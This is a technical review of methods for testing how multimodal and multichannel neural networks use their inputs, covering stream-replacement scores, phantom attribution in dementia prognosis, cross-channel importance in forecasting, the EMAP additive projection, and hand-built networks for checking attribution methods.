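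The score still has a weakness that Parcalabescu and Frank found in all accuracy-based measures. It misses cases where a stream changes a network's output without changing whether the answer is correct. Gat and colleagues themselves warn that the score may give users a false sense of security.

### Replacements from the same class

A random substitute sometimes comes from a sample with the same correct answer as the original. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, argue that such substitutes have the opposite effect to substitutes from other classes, and that the two effects can cancel out in the Perceptual Score. For example, a clearer knock from another faulty machine might correct an error, while a recording from a machine without the fault might cause one. Hu and colleagues therefore calculate the score separately for each kind of substitute.

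The table gives some of their results as percentages of accuracy lost. In the first task, a network judges whether a tweet with an image is positive, negative or neutral. In the others, it decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither.

| Fusion and replaced stream | Random substitute | Same class | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, text of the tweet | 65.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 |
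| Early fusion, premise | 42.9 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Early fusion, hypothesis | 59.8 | 42.4 | 68.5 |
| Late fusion, hypothesis | 52.3 | 7.1 | 60.7 |

These results show dilution more than cancellation. If the three classes of tweet are equally common, a third of random substitutes come from the same class and have no effect. The expected loss is two-thirds of 97.3%, or 64.9%, which is almost exactly the measured 65.0%. The same calculation reproduces the 59.8% for the hypothesis with early fusion, though it gives only 43% for late fusion. Same-class substitutes improved accuracy in a few of the networks, but always by less than 1%.

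Separating the two kinds of substitute is still worthwhile, because same-class substitutes can indicate whether the streams have to match. Replacing a tweet with another of the same sentiment didn't reduce accuracy, so the network seems to have needed only the sentiment. Replacing a hypothesis with another from the same class reduced the early-fusion network's accuracy by 42%, but the late-fusion network's by only 7%. The early-fusion network evidently needed the hypothesis that belonged to the premise. This is good evidence that early fusion led the network to compare the sentences, but it doesn't prove an interaction, because a same-class substitute that provides weaker evidence could change some answers even in an additive network.

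Hu and colleagues measure the combination more directly by applying the formula for an interaction to accuracy. Their cooperation score for the sentence task was 42.5 with early fusion and 10.6 with late fusion, which agrees with the same-class results even though they replaced missing streams with zeros. However, one of the formula's four terms doesn't come from the network. When both streams are missing, they use the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, because the network's answer to an all-zero input would depend on accidents of training. The score also measures interaction in accuracy, which can occur even when the network is additive. For example, if the additive fault detector raises an alarm only when its output exceeds 1.5, it needs both signs to do so.

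### Restoring missing tests in a dementia model

Doctors often have to use a prediction model without some of its inputs, because some tests are expensive or invasive. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied what explanations show about the missing tests. The study used data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment, 91 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. All 307 had complete records, with demographic data, cognitive tests and four costlier streams: an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid protein, measurements of spinal fluid, and a genetic test.

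Kamalov hid every possible combination of the four costly streams, 15 in all, and recorded the network's prediction for each. Restoring one hidden stream from the same person's record then showed how the prediction changed, which Kamalov calls an interventional ground truth. Restoring the PET scan changed the predicted probability by at least 0.10 in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on how the network handled missing streams. The range was 22% to 29% for spinal fluid, 20% to 26% for MRI and 3% to 10% for the genetic test. These figures don't show whether a change made the prediction more accurate for that patient.

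The attribution scores also gave credit to tests that the network had not received. Kamalov calls this *phantom attribution* and measures it as a share of the absolute Shapley values:

Σ_missing |φₖ| / Σ_all |φₖ|

The study compared five ways of handling a missing stream and used two references for the Shapley values. One was the average of each stream over the training data, and the other was a background sample of real participants.

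| Treatment of a missing stream | Phantom share, average as reference | Phantom share, real participants as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the average | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| Draw values that fit the observed streams | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Fill in the average and flag it as missing | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Use a learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Leave the stream out | 19.0% | 13.1% |

If the average both replaces a missing stream and serves as the reference, the runs with and without that stream are identical. The stream therefore gets zero credit in any network, however strongly the network responds to the substitute.

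Replacing a missing input with its average can give a different output from averaging the outputs over real inputs. Suppose a fault detector computes 2a²b, where a is the strength of a knock in a sound recording and b is 1 when an image shows a crack. If the image shows a crack and an average knock of 0.5 replaces a missing recording, the output is 0.5. If half of the real recordings contain a full knock (a = 1) and half contain none (a = 0), the outputs are 2 and 0, which average 1. The missing recording therefore appears to lower the output by 0.5, although no sound was recorded.

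The paper's description of its method doesn't quite fit these results. According to that description, a stream left out during the Shapley calculation gets the same substitute as a missing stream. The phantom share would then be zero, apart from random variation, for all five treatments, so the calculation must have used the two references instead.

Phantom attribution was largest for the PET scan, which also had the largest effect when Kamalov restored it. With real participants as the reference, the phantom share rose from 5–10% with one stream missing to 28–45% with all four missing. Predictive performance changed much less, with the AUC falling from about 0.91 on complete records to 0.88–0.90 with streams missing.

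The network processed the substitute and may have responded to it, so a phantom share isn't necessarily an error in the attribution, but it would be a mistake to read the score as evidence from the missing test. Kamalov notes that the measure also mixes the network's response to invented values with its response to knowing that a test is missing. A missing test can be informative in practice, since doctors don't order tests at random. But that may not explain much in this experiment. The networks learned from people with complete records, and any training that removed streams did so at random, so a missing stream carried no information about the outcome.

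Restoring a stream shows whether a missing test is worth ordering, which the scores do not. Kamalov gave the scores to language models to write reports for doctors. Three openly available models correctly stated whether a missing test would change the prediction in only 27% to 41% of cases. Kamalov then checked each statement against the restored data and asked for a revision when it was wrong, which raised this to 69%.

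### Related, useful and used channels in forecasting

A forecasting network may take hundreds of streams as input, such as readings from electricity meters. In *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, Choi, Park and Cho (2026) call each stream a channel and ask which other channels matter when a network forecasts one of them, the target. They measure separately whether a source channel is related to the target, whether it is useful for predicting the target, and whether a trained network uses it.

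| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Related | Size of the correlation between the source now and the target h steps later |
| Useful | Percentage by which the error of a simple predictor falls when it gets the source as well as the target's own history |
| Used | Percentage by which a trained network's error rises when another period replaces the source's history |

The simple predictor is a ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large weights. For the third measure, Choi and colleagues replace a channel's history with its history from another time, which they call a donor. The replacement is realistic for that channel but no longer matches the target. They average the result over 16 donors in their main tests and use the same donors for every source.

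Which channels are related to a target depends on the forecast length. In one set of traffic data, the ten sensors most strongly related to a target one step ahead were almost all different from the ten most strongly related 48 steps ahead. The useful channels also changed with forecast length. Choosing sources separately for each length improved the simple predictor in 21 of 32 tests, by 5.2% on average, though the median gain was only 1.0%.

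Choosing sources in the same way barely improved iTransformer, a network that uses attention to combine channels. Choi and colleagues blocked its last attention layer from using any source outside the chosen set. Choosing separately for each forecast length beat a single fixed set in 11 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.2%. On one dataset, it improved the simple predictor by 17.3% but made iTransformer 0.01% worse. Across the 20 tests, the gains in the two models had a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A small neural network given the same sources as the simple predictor showed gains similar to that predictor's, with a correlation of 0.71, so the difference isn't explained just by iTransformer being nonlinear.

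iTransformer did use the other channels. Replacing all of them together raised its error over the whole forecast in all eight tests, by 15.8% on average. But the channels it used most were neither the most useful nor the most related. Over 55 targets, the median rank correlation with use was −0.13 for usefulness and 0.02 for the relation in the data.

Lists of the top five channels by usefulness and by use overlapped more, but this overstates their agreement. Some datasets have only six possible sources, so any two lists of five share at least four channels. In the datasets with more sources, the two lists shared an average of 9% to 21% of the channels that appeared on either one.

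Choi and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the mismatch. The mismatch remained when they used one trained network for all forecast lengths. It also remained, with a median correlation of −0.35, when they measured usefulness and use by the same error over the whole forecast.

They then compared iTransformer with two other architectures, TimesNet and TimeMixer, using the same sources, test periods and donors. If channel importance depended only on the data, the three networks should rank the sources similarly. The median correlations were −0.09 between iTransformer and TimesNet, −0.01 between iTransformer and TimeMixer, and 0.10 between TimesNet and TimeMixer.

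Noisy measurements could also produce such low correlations, so Choi and colleagues checked whether each network's ranking was repeatable. They split the 16 donors into two groups of eight and compared the rankings from the two groups. They did the same with random halves of the test periods.

| Network | Electricity | Solar | ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
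| TimesNet | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 1.00 |
| TimeMixer | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.89 / 0.94 |

The first number in each cell is the correlation between donor groups and the second is the correlation between test periods. Most of the rankings are repeatable enough that noise can't explain the lack of agreement. The main exception is iTransformer on Electricity. But the rankings were much less stable across four consecutive blocks of time, and on Electricity the correlations between blocks were close to zero for iTransformer and TimesNet.

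The comparison also doesn't establish that architecture causes the disagreement. It used only one trained network per architecture for each dataset, and two iTransformers trained from different starting points might also disagree. Retraining each architecture several times would show how much of the difference comes from the architecture. The result supports the narrower conclusion that one network's ranking of channels can't be used in place of another's.

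A further experiment shows that a channel can contain information that would improve a model's forecasts even if the model does not use it. PatchTST forecasts each channel only from that channel's own history, so by design it does not rely on the others. Choi and colleagues left a trained PatchTST unchanged and added a small correction based on the other channels. In the most conservative version, this lowered the error in 12 of 16 tests, by 0.39% on average (95% confidence interval 0.16% to 0.66%).

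### Can many small effects explain a large one?

The contrast between replacing channels one at a time and replacing them together is sharpest in the Electricity data. When iTransformer forecast 192 steps ahead, replacing all 320 other channels raised the squared error at the last step by 53.3%, while replacing a single channel raised it by only 0.029% on average. If the individual effects added up, replacing all 320 would raise the error by about 9% (320 × 0.029%).

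It would be tempting to attribute the other 44 percentage points to redundancy or to interactions between channels. But squared errors don't add up, even if the network itself is additive. Suppose replacing channel j shifts the forecast by dⱼ, and the original error is e. Replacing all the channels changes the squared error by

(e + Σdⱼ)² − e² = 2eΣdⱼ + (Σdⱼ)²

If the shifts are unrelated to e, the first term averages to zero. The second term contains the product of every pair of shifts, and these products average to zero only if the shifts are independent. For n equally large shifts with an average correlation of r, the joint effect is 1 + (n − 1)r times the sum of the single effects. With 320 channels, a correlation of only 0.015 would raise the joint effect from 9% to 53%. Such a correlation is plausible because all the replacement histories come from the same donor period. If electricity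 use was high in that period, many channels could shift the forecast in the same direction. An additive network could therefore produce the whole contrast.

The 9% figure is also uncertain. Choi and colleagues tested only selected sources for six targets, favouring related and useful channels, so the average may not apply to all 320. The standard deviation across random seeds was 0.325%, eleven times the average effect. Rankings based on the last step were also much less repeatable than those based on the whole forecast, with correlations of 0.41 between donor groups and 0.18 between test periods. Replacing all the other channels still raised the error over the whole forecast by 32.1%, a large effect.

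In other tests from the same study, the sum of the single effects is far too large:

| Data and steps ahead | Average effect of one channel | Multiplied by the number of other channels | All replaced together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 192 | 0.029% | 9% | 53.3% |
| Electricity, 336 | 0.127% | 41% | 7.8% |
| Solar, 720 | 8.8% | 1,194% | 19.4% |

On the Solar data, replacing one channel did almost half as much damage as replacing all 136, perhaps partly because the two tests create different kinds of unnatural input. Replacing one channel can make that solar plant appear to be in darkness while all the others are in sunlight. Replacing all 136 with data from a single period keeps those plants consistent with each other, and only the target doesn't match them. The measured effect of a single channel may therefore include the network's response to a contradiction that real data would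 rarely contain.

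## Does the network's accuracy come from combining its inputs?

Replacing a stream tests whether a network relies on that stream. Papers that introduce multimodal networks often make a stronger claim, that a network is accurate because it processes its streams together. The usual evidence is that the network outperforms single-stream networks or a simpler multimodal one. But an additive network, which sums a separate contribution from each stream, can also outperform either, so this evidence doesn't establish the claim.

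### What a better score can mean

Suppose the strengths of a knock and a crack are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a machine is faulty when they add up to more than 1. The best classifier using only the recording reports a fault whenever the knock is stronger than 0.5, and it is right 75% of the time. The best classifier using only the image is also right 75% of the time. A network that adds the two strengths is right every time, even though it has no interaction between them.

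Researchers infer synergy from gains like this. Swift and colleagues note that an earlier glioma study did so without measuring any interaction. Their own networks also beat the single-stream baselines, even though the interactions in them were small.

The size of the gain also depends on the quality of the single-stream baseline. *The Importance of Encoder Choice* (Koloiarov, Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues, 2026) compared TIP, an elaborate network for images and tables, with classifiers that used only the table. TIP won on all seven datasets when the table-only classifier used simple preprocessing. When the classifier used features from TabICL, a strong pretrained model for tables, the same TIP network won on three, tied on three and lost on one.

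Koloiarov and colleagues suggest that part of fusion's apparent benefit comes from compensating for a weak encoder, and that the gain that remains with a strong encoder is more likely to be real. This helps estimate whether a second stream is worth having. But the remaining gain could still be additive, because their fusion formula contains a separate term for each stream as well as a product of the two.

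Comparing two multimodal networks has a similar weakness, because a network that can model interactions between its inputs may beat one that can't for other reasons. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, describe the common argument that the interactions explain at least part of the difference, and object that small differences can come from tuning, random seeds or the number of models tried. The more flexible network may also process each input better on its own. For example, a linear model on concatenated features is additive, but it is also linear within each input, so a network could beat it just by learning a nonlinear function of the image alone.

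The comparison is more informative when the encoders stay fixed and the task is known to need both streams, though we don't know this about most real tasks. *SynCo* (2026) used a task that is known to need both, where chance accuracy is 50%. Linear classifiers scored 50.0% on each stream's embedding alone and on the two joined together, but 77.6% on the output of the fusion step.

### The closest additive network

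Hessel and Lee propose comparing a trained network with an additive version of itself rather than with a different network. Their method, *empirical multimodally-additive function projection* (EMAP), needs no retraining. For a test set of N samples with two streams, it works as follows.

1. Pair stream A of every sample with stream B of every sample, and run the network on all N² pairs. Let fᵢⱼ be the output for stream A of sample i and stream B of sample j.
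2. For each i, average fᵢⱼ over all j. This row average, rᵢ, is the typical output for that signal in stream A.
3. For each j, average fᵢⱼ over all i to get the column average cⱼ.
4. Average all N² outputs to get the grand mean m.
5. Replace the network's output for sample i with rᵢ + cᵢ − m, and measure accuracy again.

For a classifier, these steps apply to each class's score separately, before the scores become probabilities.

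The formula follows from looking for the additive function gᵢ + hⱼ that minimises the total squared difference from the network:

Σᵢⱼ (fᵢⱼ − gᵢ − hⱼ)²

Setting the derivative with respect to each gᵢ to zero gives gᵢ = rᵢ − h̄, where h̄ is the average of the h values. In the same way, hⱼ = cⱼ − ḡ. Averaging the first equation over i gives ḡ + h̄ = m, so

gᵢ + hⱼ = rᵢ + cⱼ − m

The total is a convex function of the g and h values, so this is a minimum. The sum of g and h is unique, but the separate terms are not, because adding a constant to every g and subtracting it from every h leaves the sum unchanged.

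The grand mean has a minus sign because the row and column averages both include the network's general level, so adding them counts it twice. One formula in the paper has a plus sign, but the paper's algorithm, proof and worked example all use a minus sign. In the worked example, the first of three samples has an output of −1.3, a row average of −0.4 and a column average of 0.2, and the grand mean is 0.6. Subtracting the grand mean gives −0.8, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, while adding it would give +0.4 and reverse the predicted class.

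What the projection removes is an average of the interactions defined earlier:

fᵢⱼ − rᵢ − cⱼ + m = average over all k and l of [fᵢⱼ − fᵢₗ − fₖⱼ + fₖₗ]

Each bracket is the interaction measured against a reference made up of stream A from sample k and stream B from sample l. EMAP therefore uses every sample in the test set as a reference in turn. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) uses functional ANOVA, the statistical method behind EMAP, because it avoids choosing a reference. The result still depends on the test set, since a different one would give different averages.

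The projection minimizes that squared difference with all N² pairs weighted equally, but it need not be the most accurate additive classifier or the closest one to the network on the N real samples. It is informative because it includes the mismatched pairs. On the real samples alone, if every signal occurs only once, setting gᵢ to the network's output for sample i and every h to zero would reproduce all the outputs, however strongly the streams interact.

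### XOR and the additive detector

Suppose a fault detector outputs +1 when exactly one of the two signs is present and −1 otherwise, and the test set contains all four combinations equally often.

| XOR detector | No crack | Crack | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knock | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Knock | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Column average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every average is zero, so the projection is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 for all four combinations. If the right answer follows the same rule as the detector, the detector is always correct, but its projection is no more accurate than guessing.

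| Additive detector | No crack | Crack | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knock | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Knock | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Column average | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

For a knock with a crack, the projection is 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2, and for a knock alone it is 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1. The projection reproduces all four outputs exactly, as it does for any additive network.

### What happened to accuracy in 2020

Hessel and Lee first checked that EMAP lowers accuracy when a task needs an interaction. They generated pairs of random vectors, transformed them into two inputs of different lengths, and had models predict whether the dot product of the original vectors was positive. Under EMAP, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, and that of a support vector machine able to multiply features fell from 99.6% to 49.4%. A linear model's accuracy stayed at 52.8%, close to guessing.

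They then tested LXMERT on VQA2 and GQA, two sets of questions about images whose designers balanced the answers to make the image necessary.

| Dataset | LXMERT | With EMAP | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA2 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Much of LXMERT's accuracy on these datasets therefore comes from interactions. Without them, it is about as accurate as earlier networks were from the question alone, which was 44.3% and 41.1% on the full test sets.

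The results were very different for seven tasks built from social media posts, whose designers had not balanced them this way. The table gives scores (accuracy, AUC or F1, all out of 100) for the best single-stream model, a linear model on both streams, the best model capable of interactions, and that model's projection.

| Task | Single stream | Linear | Interactive | With EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
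| Instagram, author's intent | 89.9 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram, semiotic relation | 71.8 | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram, contextual relation | 81.2 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter, image–text relation | 47.2 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit, which post is more popular | 61.1 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter, sentiment (small set) | 73.3 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter, sentiment (larger set) | 73.1 | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

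The larger sentiment set is the clearest example of why one model outperforming another isn't enough to show interaction. The SVM beat the linear model by 4.8 points, and 4.6 of those points remained after EMAP removed every interaction. The advantage must have come mostly from better use of each stream separately.

The projection did clearly worse than the full model only on the task about how a tweet's image and text relate, where it lost 2.4 points. One of that task's questions is whether the image shows what the text mentions, which is hard to answer without comparing the two. The task's creators had attributed part of their neural network's advantage over an additive baseline to interaction, and the EMAP result supports that kind of explanation. The creators of the Instagram tasks had also stressed that image and text together create new meaning, but on those tasks the projection matched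 the full model to within 0.2 points.

On the six tasks without a clear loss, the model and its projection chose the same class for more than 95% of samples. Hessel and Lee compare this with an average agreement of 96% between models retrained from different random seeds, but that average combines different results for two types of model. Retraining changed more answers than EMAP did on the three tasks where the best model was a version of LXMERT, but fewer on the four where it was an SVM. For example, EMAP changed 4.4% of answers about intent, while retraining changed 0.1%. The SVMs' interactions affected some answers but didn't make them much more accurate, since among the changed answers where either version was right, the original was right only 51% to 53% of the time.

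These models are small and old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of what newer models can do. They still show that a model able to use interactions, such as LXMERT, may gain almost nothing from them on another task.

### What unchanged accuracy leaves open

Accuracy can stay the same while the outputs change a lot. Suppose the AND and OR detectors raise an alarm when their output exceeds 1, and the four combinations are again equally common.

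| Network | Outputs (neither, knock, crack, both) | Projection | Variance due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0% |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 2 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 33% |
| OR | 0, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 33% |
| XOR | −1, 1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% |

The projections of the AND and OR detectors raise an alarm in the same cases as the originals, so EMAP leaves their accuracy unchanged even though neither network is additive. Also reporting the share of output variance that comes from the interaction, as in the last column, would show that they are not additive without any further runs.

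With one yes-or-no feature per stream, there are 16 possible rules. Hessel and Lee found that additive classifiers can follow 14 of them, including AND and OR, but not XOR or its opposite. With three features per stream, they sampled more than 5 million random rules and found none that an additive classifier could follow perfectly. If a network has learned the complicated logical rules a task requires, its accuracy should therefore drop under EMAP.

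Accuracy can also fall because of the network's outputs for pairs of inputs that never occur, since EMAP includes such pairs in its averages. Suppose again that half the machines are faulty, and that knock and crack both occur in every faulty machine and in no healthy one. A detector outputs −1 with neither sign, +1 with both and +5 with either alone, and raises an alarm above 0, so it is right about every machine. Its average output is 2 without a given sign and 3 with it, and the grand mean is 2.5, so the projection is 1.5 for healthy machines and 3.5 for faulty ones. EMAP therefore raises an alarm for every machine, and accuracy falls to 50%. The detector does have an interaction, but either sign would be enough to classify these machines, and accuracy fell because of the detector's outputs for one sign alone, which no machine produces.

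Removing an interaction can even improve a network's predictions, if the interaction it learned is false. On the small sentiment set the score rose from 75.5 to 75.9, though with only 603 tweets this could easily be chance. When the true response to each combination of inputs is known, *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* splits the interaction in a model's predictions into a part that follows the true interaction and an unrelated part, which it calls hallucinated. EMAP removes both parts together, so the effects of a useful interaction and a harmful one on accuracy could cancel out.

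The number of model runs EMAP needs grows with the square of the test set's size, and 500 samples require 250,000 runs. For larger sets, Hessel and Lee average the results over random subsets of about 500. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) uses a much smaller design for models that take sound and images, running all four combinations of the audio and images from two items at a time. On questions about the sound, the interaction in the original model was −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.27), smaller than the effect of swapping either stream. According to the paper, this is consistent with saturation when both streams support "yes". This design measures changes in the output directly, so it can detect interactions that don't change the answer.

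### Does the task need combination?

An EMAP result applies to one network on one dataset. If accuracy doesn't fall, the task may not need an interaction between inputs, or the network may have failed to learn one that would help. Hessel and Lee also suggest that interactions may take more training data to learn, or that a network may process each input too poorly to have much to combine.

An experiment in *SynIB* (Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can score well while missing a necessary interaction between its inputs. Most of the artificial samples could be solved from a single input stream, but a few followed an XOR rule, which requires combining streams. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 94.4% accuracy overall but only 50.1% on the XOR samples. It had fitted the XOR samples in its training data almost perfectly, so it had memorised them instead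 of learning the rule.

Kontras and colleagues looked for real samples that need both streams by collecting those that every single-stream model got wrong. These made up 26.5% of the test set for hateful memes, 12.7% for sarcasm, 11.6% for humour and 2.5% for sentiment. *MSCR* (2026) similarly reports how often a multimodal network is right when both single-stream predictors are wrong.

Selecting the samples that both single-stream classifiers get wrong is a convenient way to find candidates, but an additive network may solve them too. Suppose 40% of machines have a knock, 40% independently have a crack, and only machines with both are faulty. A machine with a knock then has a 40% chance of being faulty, so the best classifier using only the recording never reports a fault. The same is true of the best classifier using only the image, so both miss every faulty machine. An additive detector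 that counts each sign as 1 and raises an alarm when the sum is above 1.5 finds them all. The method can also miss samples that do need an interaction. In a pure XOR task, each single-stream classifier is right half the time by chance, so if their guesses are independent, both are wrong on only a quarter of the samples.

### Sensor benchmarks with one-channel anomalies

Another approach is to examine the data without training a network. *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (Pinet, Cumin and colleagues, June 2026) does this for eight datasets commonly used to test anomaly detectors. The datasets contain readings from water systems, spacecraft, servers and the sun, with 9 to 79 channels each. Many recent detectors model relations between channels, on the assumption that some anomalies are hard to find in any single channel.

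Pinet and colleagues compared each labelled anomaly with the 300 normal time steps before it, using two tests. An anomaly passes the single-channel test if any channel moves more than three standard deviations from its normal average. It passes the cross-channel test if the correlation between any two channels changes by more than 0.1. They ran the cross-channel test with three measures of correlation, two of which also allowed for delays between channels. An anomaly that passes only the cross-channel test would require a detector that compares channels.

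None of the 373 anomalies lasting at least ten time steps passed only the cross-channel test at any correlation threshold tried up to 0.8. Two did when the single-channel threshold was raised to four standard deviations, and 34 (9%) did at the most extreme settings.

The tests were checked on generated data to see whether they could find anomalies that appear only in the relations between channels. The data had nine wave-shaped channels with shared noise. Reversing the noise in some channels, or shifting some channels in time, changed the relations between channels but kept the distribution of values within each. The tests labelled 99.2% of 24,000 cases as cross-channel only and the rest as both cross-channel and within-channel.

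The synthetic check is less demanding than it appears. A wave stays within fixed limits, so its values rarely go beyond three standard deviations. Real readings have no such limits, and an anomaly passes the single-channel test if it contains just one extreme value. If readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them go beyond three standard deviations. An anomaly-free stretch of 100 steps with 38 channels would contain about ten such values and pass the test. Applying the tests to anomaly-free stretches of the same length would show how often this happens.

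The duration of the deviations is better evidence. On six of the eight datasets, the median anomaly had a channel beyond three standard deviations for 89% to 100% of its duration, depending on the dataset. With a threshold of ten standard deviations, the median was still between 81% and 95% on four datasets, which ordinary fluctuations can hardly explain.

The evidence is weaker for the other datasets. In the two spacecraft datasets, almost all channels are binary, so standard deviations are not very informative. A search for unusual patterns within single channels found 64 of the 74 anomalies that had passed both tests. The solar dataset has 6,137 anomalies, but only two were long enough for the cross-channel test. The single-channel test missed 1,056 of the short ones, and detecting some of those might require comparing channels.

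An anomaly visible in one channel could still be easier to recognise with several. For example, a sudden rise in a server's processor load may be normal if network traffic rises too, so a detector that compares the two channels could avoid a false alarm. The two tests cover only labelled anomalies, so they can't measure this benefit.

Comparing detectors could show whether accuracy comes from combining inputs. Pinet and colleagues trained two versions of a detector called CrossAD, one that treats each channel separately and one that reads them together. The joint version did no better on any of seven datasets. But the researchers kept only one channel of the spacecraft data, so the two versions had to tie there. The versions also tied on the solar data, for no obvious reason. The joint version scored lower by less than 0.01 on three other datasets, and on a water-quality dataset it scored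 0.08 against the separate version's 0.62 on a measure based on precision and recall.

CrossAD may also be a poor choice for this comparison. On the synthetic anomalies with reversed noise, its joint version had an AUC of 0.55, barely above chance, while a simple linear network that reads all channels together averaged 0.84. Relations between channels are the only evidence of these anomalies, and CrossAD barely uses them, so its results can't show whether such relations would help on real data. Running the linear network on the real datasets, with and without access to the other channels, would be a fairer test.

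## Which methods are right when the answer is known in advance?

On real data, nobody knows exactly how a trained network uses its inputs, so when two attribution methods disagree, we can't tell which is right. Researchers therefore also test the methods on artificial problems with a known answer. They can build a known rule into the data, set a network's weights by hand, or disconnect part of the input from the output.

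### Three ways to know the answer

Suppose an experimenter generates recordings and images so that a machine is faulty exactly when its recording contains a knock or its image shows a crack, but not both. This rule determines what evidence the data contain, but a network trained on the data may not follow it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, avoid this uncertainty by choosing every weight of the network themselves. Their main network finds the most common colour among the patches in an image. It first checks each pixel against a list of target colours, using ReLU units. For a whole number x, the expression

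step(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two such steps gives a unit that responds to a single number N:

match(x, N) = ReLU(step(x, N − 1) − step(x, N))

A pixel has the target colour (R, G, B) if its red, green and blue values all match, so the colour detector is an AND of three inputs:

ReLU(match(r, R) + match(g, G) + match(b, B) − 2)

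Later layers count the matching pixels. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, so it is comparable in size to a small trained image classifier.

Knowing exactly what a network computes doesn't settle which scores are right. The AND fault detector is also a hand-set network, yet the Shapley value gives its two signs 1 each and occlusion gives them 2 each. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by making every relevant pixel equally relevant, so any sensible method should give pixels of the same colour the same score. DeepSHAP, one of the Shapley-type methods, highlighted the right pixels but gave some of them positive scores and others negative ones, even when they were close together and similar in colour.

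The third approach is to cut the connection between an input and the output. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) introduced a test that does this, called DiFull. It arranges several images in a grid and builds the network so that only one cell can influence the score for a given class. Any credit an attribution method gives to the other cells is then an error. PatchTST forecasts each channel using only that channel's own history, so it would allow the same test with whole streams in place of grid cells.

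| Source of the answer | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted rule | Which evidence predicts the label | Whether the trained network uses that evidence |
| Hand-set weights | What the network computes | How a method performs on trained networks |
| Disconnected input | That the input has no effect on the output | How the connected inputs should share the credit |

The version of SHAP that averages over matching cases in the data would fail the disconnection test, because in the earlier example it gave the unused image as much credit as the recording. But the test is easy to pass, since a method that gives every input a score of zero would pass it.

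A single failure on a hand-set network is also much stronger evidence against a method than a success is for it, because the failure disproves the claim that the method works on all networks of that type. A success shows only that the method worked on one of them, so Zhang and colleagues treat their test as a sanity check.

Zhang and colleagues also used a hand-set network to study what happens when a test replaces part of the input. Trained networks can respond unpredictably to inputs unlike their training data. To imitate this, they added units that react to any unfamiliar colour and connected them at random to the counting layers. The network still only counts pixels on ordinary images, but if a test paints over some pixels with an unfamiliar colour, the new units also affect the output. They conclude that the usual checks, which judge attributions by changing pixels, are unreliable.

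### When the network learns another rule

Planted rules are the easiest of the three to use with ordinary trained networks. Their main weakness is that a network may learn a different rule that works equally well. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the objects in the centre of an image and those at its edge were both relevant to the label, but the trained network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that correctly gave the centre no credit would have failed a test based on the planted rule.

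A network can also reach high accuracy without learning part of the rule. In Kontras and colleagues' work, the network that reached 94.4% accuracy overall did no better than chance on the samples that required an exclusive-or.

Experimenters can use the network's behaviour to check which rule it learned:

- They can make the label independent of every stream except one. A network that is much more accurate than guessing must then use that stream.
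- They can put the planted sign into inputs where the other evidence indicates a different answer, and count how often the network follows the sign.
- If there are few possible inputs, they can test all of them. A network that is always right then makes the same decisions as the planted rule, although its numerical outputs may still vary in ways the rule does not specify.

The first two checks show that the network uses a particular stream or sign, but not that it uses nothing else. Shuffling the supposedly irrelevant streams would test that directly.

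### Counterfactual modality attribution

*One Map Does Not Fit All* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2021) compared 16 attribution methods on medical images made up of several types of scan. Most methods broadly captured which type of scan mattered, but they didn't consistently highlight the important features within each type.

Hasić and colleagues published a more direct test in August 2026, together with their own method, counterfactual modality attribution (CMA). Its reference inputs are counterfactuals, which are edited versions of the input that change the network's prediction. CMA generates them as follows.

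1. An image diffusion model, trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, adds noise to the image and removes it again. This can alter the whole image or only a small window.
2. A similar model for text replaces selected lines or sentences with others from the training data.
3. The program runs the classifier on many edited pairs and concentrates on those that most reduce the probability of the original prediction.
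4. It accepts a pair if the predicted class changes and the new prediction survives several further rounds of adding and removing noise in the image.
5. It keeps a few accepted pairs as references, favouring those close to the original and with different texts.

If no pair passes, CMA uses the pair that lowers the log-odds most and marks the search as unsuccessful. CMA found edits that changed the prediction for all the digit images in the study and for 98.5% of the chest X-rays.

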